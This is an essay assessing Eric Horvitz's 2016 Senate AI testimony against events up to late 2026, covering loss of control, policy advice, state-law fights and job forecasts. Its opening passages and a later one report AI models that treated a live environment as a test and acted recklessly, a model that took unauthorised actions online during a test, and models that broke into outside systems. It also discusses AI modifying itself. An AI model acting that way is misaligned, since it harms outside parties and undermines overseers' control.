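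Horvitz had warned in a footnote about systems that leave the "closed world" of testing and meet surprises in the open world. In this case, the models were already in the open world but had been told otherwise in their instructions. The testers' safety case relied on a false assumption, the same weakness Horvitz had pointed out in guarantees from control theory. Better fail-safe design would have added a barrier that worked even if the one connection was set up incorrectly.

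The models also deserve some of the blame, though how much is debatable. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic appearance was weak evidence that a system was real. The models were also running without the safeguards on Anthropic's released versions. But Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a separate case that an accidental connection can't explain. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

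### Loss of control

Horvitz's written statement has one sentence about AI escaping human control. "Fears have also been expressed", he wrote, that smart systems might modify themselves and "shift their own operating parameters and machinery". He did not say who had these fears or whether he shared them. He grouped them with other concerns as directions for research, and none of his remedies specifically addresses self-modification.

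Cruz raised loss of control when he asked, "How concerned should we be about the general prospects of AI," and then when Skynet would go online. According to Route Fifty, Horvitz replied that there was a lot of hyperbole about AI, especially in Hollywood, and that Skynet's abilities were nowhere near possible with current technology. But he thought it would help to work now on basic questions, such as how to stop systems from updating themselves or changing their own programming. CRA, the computing researchers' association, also reported him as saying that it was useful to imagine bad outcomes in order to thwart them. His spoken answer went a little further than his written one, because in it he treated self-modification as something to prevent.

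The day before the hearing, Gizmodo's *Ted Cruz, Notable Human Man, Launches Investigation Into Artificial Intelligence* repeated a remark Horvitz made in 2015 about people losing control of AI: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." ITPro also printed his reason, without which the remark sounds complacent. He expected people to be "very proactive in terms of how we field AI systems", so his prediction was partly about what people would do.

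He also doubted, on technical grounds, some writers' idea that an AI system could design a smarter version of itself, which would design a smarter one again, until the process ran away. Dietterich and Horvitz thought this conflicted with what computer scientists know about how hard learning and reasoning are. For example, suppose that finding the best plan means checking every combination of $n$ yes-or-no choices. There are $2^n$ combinations, so a machine that can check $C$ of them can handle about $\log_2 C$ choices. A successor a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more.

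This argument is weaker than it looks because it applies to finding the best answer in the hardest cases, and a system can be very capable without doing that. Neural networks do well on many problems that seem hopeless by this kind of count. Dietterich and Horvitz acknowledged that self-design "might still lead to significant jumps in competencies". They judged the risk of losing control "very small and far in the future" but wanted researchers to study it anyway.

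Horvitz's earlier views may explain why he told the senators so little about loss of control, though there is no direct evidence that they do. In his 2014 memo, he gave the subject its own heading and asked what research would help. But he also worried that premature anxiety could slow or even stop valuable AI research, and he expected delays in putting useful AI to work to matter more than the dangers some people had raised. The Stanford study's first report, published in September 2016, expressed a similar view. GeekWire summed it up as advice to put away "Terminator" nightmares for at least 15 years.

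Horvitz later expressed more concern. He signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority". The center published it on 30 May 2023, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). In *Now, Later, and Lasting*, Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) wrote that the next several decades "may well be a turning point for humanity".

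In June 2026 Horvitz and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, published an editorial in *Science* about a narrowing window in which people can still understand AI. They wrote that "AI systems are now designed and refined by AI systems through recursive cycles" (quoted in TechRadar, *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*). They feared that these cycles could outpace human understanding, and proposed that systems that help build other systems should also produce explanations people can examine. They warned that without such efforts, people may come to depend on systems they "can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide" (quoted in Pettersen, 2026, *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*).

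There was already evidence of AI helping to improve AI. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding system built on its Gemini models, had found a faster way to do one of the calculations used in training Gemini. That cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, a useful gain but far from an intelligence explosion. People still had to give AlphaEvolve its problems and the programs that scored its attempts, but AI that takes part in its own development was no longer "far in the future".

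Horvitz may have changed his mind about the risk of losing control of AI. In 2015 he was confident that people would not lose control and doubted that runaway self-improvement was possible. Eleven years later he described AI systems refining AI systems as both real and dangerous.

One can also read this as a change of emphasis. Horvitz had organised a panel on long-term risks in 2008, listed loss of control in 2014 and called for research on it in 2015. His optimism had always depended on people taking precautions, so he could have become less confident in people without changing his view of the technology. The *Science* editorial fits this reading, because Horvitz and West worried that "we will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI", which is a fear about human neglect more than about machines that rebel. His signature on the extinction statement doesn't show which reading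 is right, because the statement gives no probability and doesn't say how extinction would happen.

His view of the timing seems to have changed much more than his advice, which is to study the problem early and make sure people can see what the systems are doing. The senators heard that advice in 2016, but in his written statement he gave them little reason to think it urgent.

### What he left out

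The written statement does not mention superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), racing between developers, fake video and audio made with AI, or the use of AI to make biological weapons.

Superintelligence was the best known of these. Dietterich and Horvitz had cited Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about it, and the White House survey had discussed the idea and concluded that it should have little influence on current policy. Horvitz left it out of his testimony. He could have told the senators that he agreed with the survey, which would have let them ask him why.

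*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) had also modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each tempted to cut corners on safety to finish sooner. In the model, the danger grew with the number of teams, and it could also grow as the teams learned more about one another's progress. Horvitz had written about competitive pressure in 2014, but only in connection with weapons. At the hearing, competition came up mainly as a reason to go faster. CRA reported that the whole panel agreed the United States must not give up its lead.

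The signs of synthetic media were recent but public. Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues (2016) had shown in *Face2Face* how to transfer one person's facial expressions onto another person's face in a video as it played. Earlier in the month of the hearing, Adobe demonstrated software that could make a recorded voice say words the speaker had never spoken, and people immediately warned about forgery.

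Biological misuse is the testimony's easiest omission to excuse. In February 2016 the US director of national intelligence had listed genome editing among threats from weapons of mass destruction, but had not linked it to AI. Dietterich and Horvitz came fairly close to this risk in 2015, when they worried about giving an autonomous system control of devices that can synthesise biologically active molecules. However, they were concerned about poor oversight of the machine rather than a person who wanted to do harm. By June 2024 Horvitz counted biosecurity and "information and media integrity" among AI's recognised risks.

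## What became of its policy advice?

Horvitz ended his written statement with six recommendations:

1. Invest public money in AI research.
2. Pay for research on AI's effects on society, drawing on law, policy, psychology, economics and ethics.
3. Give citizens and researchers easy access to government data, where privacy and security allow.
4. Have government, industry and civil society work out ethical guidelines together, which might later become formal industry standards.
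5. Protect privacy in ways that don't hold back innovation.
6. Train people for technical jobs, and retrain those already in work.

Horvitz did not ask for a binding AI law, licences for developers or testing by outsiders. The closest he came to asking for a law was on privacy, where he wanted "policy frameworks". In his section on safety, he wrote that "best practices may be needed" for testing new systems and reporting the results, but he did not say who should write them or whether anyone would have to follow them.

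### Research money and data

Brockman told the senators that the federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related research in 2015, and cited evidence that the best level of spending on basic research would be two to four times the actual level. Stanford's AI Index later put spending by agencies outside defence at $1.7 billion for 2022. Spending clearly grew, but it's hard to say by how much, because the two totals cover different agencies and officials have changed what they count as AI.

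Three of the four witnesses at the hearing, Horvitz, Moore and Chien, went on to serve on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. In 2021 the commission asked for much more than Horvitz had in 2016, urging the government to double its non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Federal spending stayed far below that. Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year, though most of that was for buildings and chips rather than research.

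Companies made the advances that led most directly to today's language models, but they built on work that universities had kept going when few companies wanted it. Brockman made this point in 2016, crediting the technology that Google and Microsoft relied on to "a small group of maverick academics". Horvitz still thinks public research funding matters. He has warned that US cuts to academic research funding could push talent abroad and give rivals an edge, according to a Financial Times summary carried by the newsletter Ben's Bites.

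Research on AI's social effects received modest funding. In 2023, for example, the National Science Foundation and its partners gave $20 million to a University of Maryland-led institute for trustworthy AI.

Congress followed the advice on data most directly. A law signed in January 2019 told federal agencies to publish their data in formats that computers can read, unless they had a reason not to. Language models were trained mostly on data from the web, so this mattered less for them than for science. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained on a public archive that US agencies help to fund.

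### From guidelines to more guidelines

The Partnership on AI was the obvious place to develop the ethical guidelines Horvitz wanted, and it produced some useful work. In 2019 it published a report on software that advises judges on bail, the example Horvitz had used to warn the senators about bias. The Partnership listed ten requirements for such software and said that existing tools largely failed to meet them. It also launched a public database of AI incidents in 2020 and issued guidance in 2023 on synthetic media and on releasing large models safely.

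The Partnership had no power to make its members follow any of this. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020, saying it had found no evidence that the Partnership had changed its corporate members' attitudes. Access Now also wanted a ban on some uses of face recognition, which the Partnership did not support. This doesn't prove that the Partnership had no influence, since a company may quietly drop a bad idea after a meeting, but outsiders have no good way to check whether that happens.

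The federal government also chose guidance. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. That July, seven companies, including Microsoft, promised the White House to have outsiders test their models for security before release. In October President Biden went further and ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

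In September 2026, Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed another set of promises, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and adds that eventually "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law, as quoted in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Horvitz used similar wording in 2016, when he wrote that "it may make sense to establish more formal industry standards" as experience with AI broadened.

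### Cruz and the fight over state laws

States have gone further than Congress. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law, and Texas banned certain harmful uses of AI.

Cruz, who had chaired the 2016 hearing, became one of the main opponents of such laws. By 2025 he chaired the full Senate Commerce Committee. That May, House Republicans added a clause to Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states and localities from regulating AI for a decade (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI*). Cruz led the effort to get a version through the Senate. The conservative Heritage Foundation called the proposal a "federal AI power grab", and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Cruz voted with the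 majority after his effort had failed.

Cruz's reasons were mainly about China. Tribune News Service's *Ted Cruz's Campaign to Keep Government Out of AI* describes him asking Elon Musk how likely a *Terminator*-style takeover was, much as he had asked Horvitz's panel about Skynet. Musk put it at 10 or 20 percent within ten years. Cruz said on his podcast that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese." He was joking, but he also said seriously that beating China justified the risk.

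A more ordinary argument for overriding state laws is that a company should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. *How The U.S. "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shape AI Regulation*, a letter in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, regretted the ban's defeat for that reason. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) attributed the campaign to "conservative ideology, cash, and China". In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal state laws by order.

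Cruz does not oppose every rule. He wrote the 2025 law that makes websites remove intimate images posted without consent, including ones made with AI. In 2026 he was also negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. A draft from Senate talks that September would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary could have demanded proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). By the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar both said their talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

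That same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, a procedure any one senator can stop. Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to give the board access at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Cruz objected, saying the bill gave the board too much power and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges".

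### Where the law stood in late 2026

Congress had passed no general law on AI safety by December 2026. It had also passed no general privacy law by the end of 2025, though about 20 states had written their own. A House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, but the full House never voted on it.

The government intervened even without a law on AI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide because of a cybersecurity risk. Weeks later officials pressed OpenAI to limit early access to its GPT-5.6 models to partners the government had vetted. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Fortune (2026) that the country had "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and that businesses could not plan as a result. Horvitz had hoped that a light touch would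 protect innovation, but companies faced sudden orders under a law written for another purpose.

The politics may soon change, because Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Cruz will then lose his chairmanship. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, has proposed a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). Chris Van Hollen, who is running for majority leader, wants mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). In a letter, John Hickenlooper asked both candidates for majority leader to consider banning AI systems from improving themselves (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). These are still proposals, and a Republican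 president can veto any bill that results from them.

### Did voluntary standards delay binding rules?

In 2016 there was a good case for starting with voluntary standards. AI systems were narrow, and nobody knew that language models would become the centre of the field. The European Union's experience supports this. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out. Voluntary guidance can also prepare the way for law. Texas, for example, gives companies a legal defence if they have followed NIST's framework. Some people still think it is too early to go beyond voluntary guidance. In *AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky argues that governments are rushing to regulate what they don't understand and that existing laws may already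 cover many of the risks.

The case against Horvitz's advice relies on what happened next. He named no date, level of AI ability or kind of accident at which voluntary guidelines should give way to something firmer, so a company could agree with him completely and still say in any year that the time had not come. Merve Hickok, who heads a policy research group, told a House committee in March 2023, "We do not have the guardrails in place, the laws that we need." Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame the lack of such laws on the Senate's decision to do much of its AI work in private in 2023.

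Commercial pressure has grown too. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price. Some company leaders also have doubts. When the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had elected him and Sam Altman, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one," according to Fortune. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's increasingly urgent warnings were meeting resistance in Washington.

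Still, voluntary standards don't account for all of the delay. Congress also failed to pass a privacy law, even though such a law had wide support and did not depend on anyone's view of how fast AI would improve. Congress might well have failed to regulate AI even if Horvitz had asked it to. The fairest complaint is that he didn't ask for regulation or say when he would.

### What Horvitz says now

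Horvitz spoke about the proposed ban on state AI laws in June 2025, but it isn't certain how strongly he opposed it. The Guardian first reported in its headline that he said Trump's plan would "hold us back". Three days later the paper changed the headline to *Regulation 'done properly' can help with AI progress, says Microsoft chief scientist*. He may have used "hold us back" to paraphrase what officials said about regulation. The revised headline is the safer guide to his view, which still differs somewhat from Cruz's. The paper also removed from the subheading a mention of reports that Microsoft was lobbying for the ban along with Google, Meta and Amazon.

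Microsoft itself had already proposed in May 2023 that the government license the most capable models, which went far beyond any of the six recommendations in Horvitz's 2016 testimony.

In February 2026 a Stanford graduate asked Horvitz about the open questions in AI safety assessment. He replied, "At some point, the companies producing these models become like electric power companies." The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026) interpreted this to mean that the companies can't guarantee safety in every use of their models. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, since a power company can't stop someone from using a faulty toaster. Horvitz also told the audience that hospitals should test medical AI on their own patients' data.

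But the comparison with electricity is a poor argument for leaving AI companies alone. Governments regulate power companies closely, building codes cover wiring, and independent laboratories test appliances. Unlike electricity, AI models can also choose what to do. In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into outside systems during tests run by the developers and their partners, so there was no downstream customer to blame.

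### The job forecasts

Horvitz called the need to train and retrain American workers "urgent". One forecast he cited had jobs for computer and information analysts growing by almost 20 percent by 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines this group as computer systems analysts and information security analysts.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2014 | Jobs in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems analysts | 568,000 | 521,000 | −8% |
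| Information security analysts | 83,000 | 183,000 | +120% |
| Both together | 651,000 | 704,000 | +8% |

The comparison is rough because the bureau changed some of its job categories in between, but growth was well short of 20 percent. Software developer jobs, which are not in this group, grew much more, from about 1.1 million to about 1.7 million. People who followed Horvitz's general advice and learned to program in 2016 probably did well, though those who trained specifically for the jobs in the forecast might have ended up in a shrinking occupation.

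His other forecast, that as many as 2 million manufacturing jobs could go unfilled within a decade, came from Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute, an industry group. It's difficult to check because official statistics count the jobs open at one moment, not the jobs that employers failed to fill over ten years. Manufacturing openings peaked at around a million after the pandemic and had fallen by roughly half by 2025. Many were ordinary vacancies that employers soon filled. In 2024 Deloitte and the institute forecast a shortage of similar size for the next decade, 1.9 million unfilled jobs by 2033, so these forecasts are not much of a guide to policy.

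Horvitz also cited more than 5 million unfilled positions as evidence of "deficits in our workforce". That figure covers the whole economy, including restaurants and shops, and some vacancies are normal even when workers have the right skills.

### Young programmers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that AI is hurting young programmers. It uses monthly records on millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 percent between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up.

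To separate AI from other causes, they ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared the most and least exposed jobs within the same company in the same month. This removes the effect of anything that affects all of a company's jobs equally, such as a bad year for sales. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed jobs still fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

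The fall could also have other causes. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. A tax change that year also made companies spread deductions for software development over several years, which made programmers more expensive to employ. The comparison within companies doesn't fully rule out the tax change as a cause, because it affected a company's programmers much more than its receptionists. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern when they left out technology companies and computer jobs. That strengthens the case that AI affects young workers in general, but it doesn't show how much of the fall among programmers was due to AI. The timing also fits AI poorly as an explanation, since the fall began around the release of ChatGPT, before AI could do much of a programmer's job.

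Other studies found smaller effects. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no effect on either by the end of 2024, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1 percent. But they surveyed people who already had these jobs, so they could easily have missed young people who never got one. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived.

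On this evidence, AI had probably reduced hiring of young programmers by 2025, though the amount is uncertain. The data stop before the latest models, which can finish software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, so the effect may have grown since. Senator Hickenlooper was expressing a widespread worry, not reporting a measurement, when he wrote in a November 2026 letter that AI was "removing the first rung of the traditional career ladder".

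### Is training still the right remedy?

Horvitz feared a widening gap between people with and without technical skills, and listed young people among those most at risk. He did not foresee that young people who had the skills might be among the first to suffer. That makes "train more people for technical jobs" weaker advice than it was in 2016, but not bad advice. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that 6.1 percent of recent computer science graduates were unemployed in 2023, a higher rate than for art history graduates. Yet those who found work were much less likely than most graduates to be in jobs that didn't need a degree.

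Retraining also works better in some forms than others. A large randomised study of federal job programmes, which Mathematica ran for the Labor Department, found little sign that offering money for training raised people's earnings over the following two and a half years. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of programmes that choose applicants carefully and train them for particular employers' needs, in information technology among other fields. These programmes raised earnings by 14 to 39 percent in the year after training. Horvitz's advice that governments should first "identify the skills that are most in demand" fits this evidence well. But a student starting a four-year degree needs to know which skills employers will want when it ends, and AI has made that much harder to predict.

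Horvitz now talks about more than technical skills. At Stanford in February 2026, he said that caring for people and mastering a craft will become more valuable as automation takes over routine mental work. None of the six recommendations in his 2016 testimony covered training in either.
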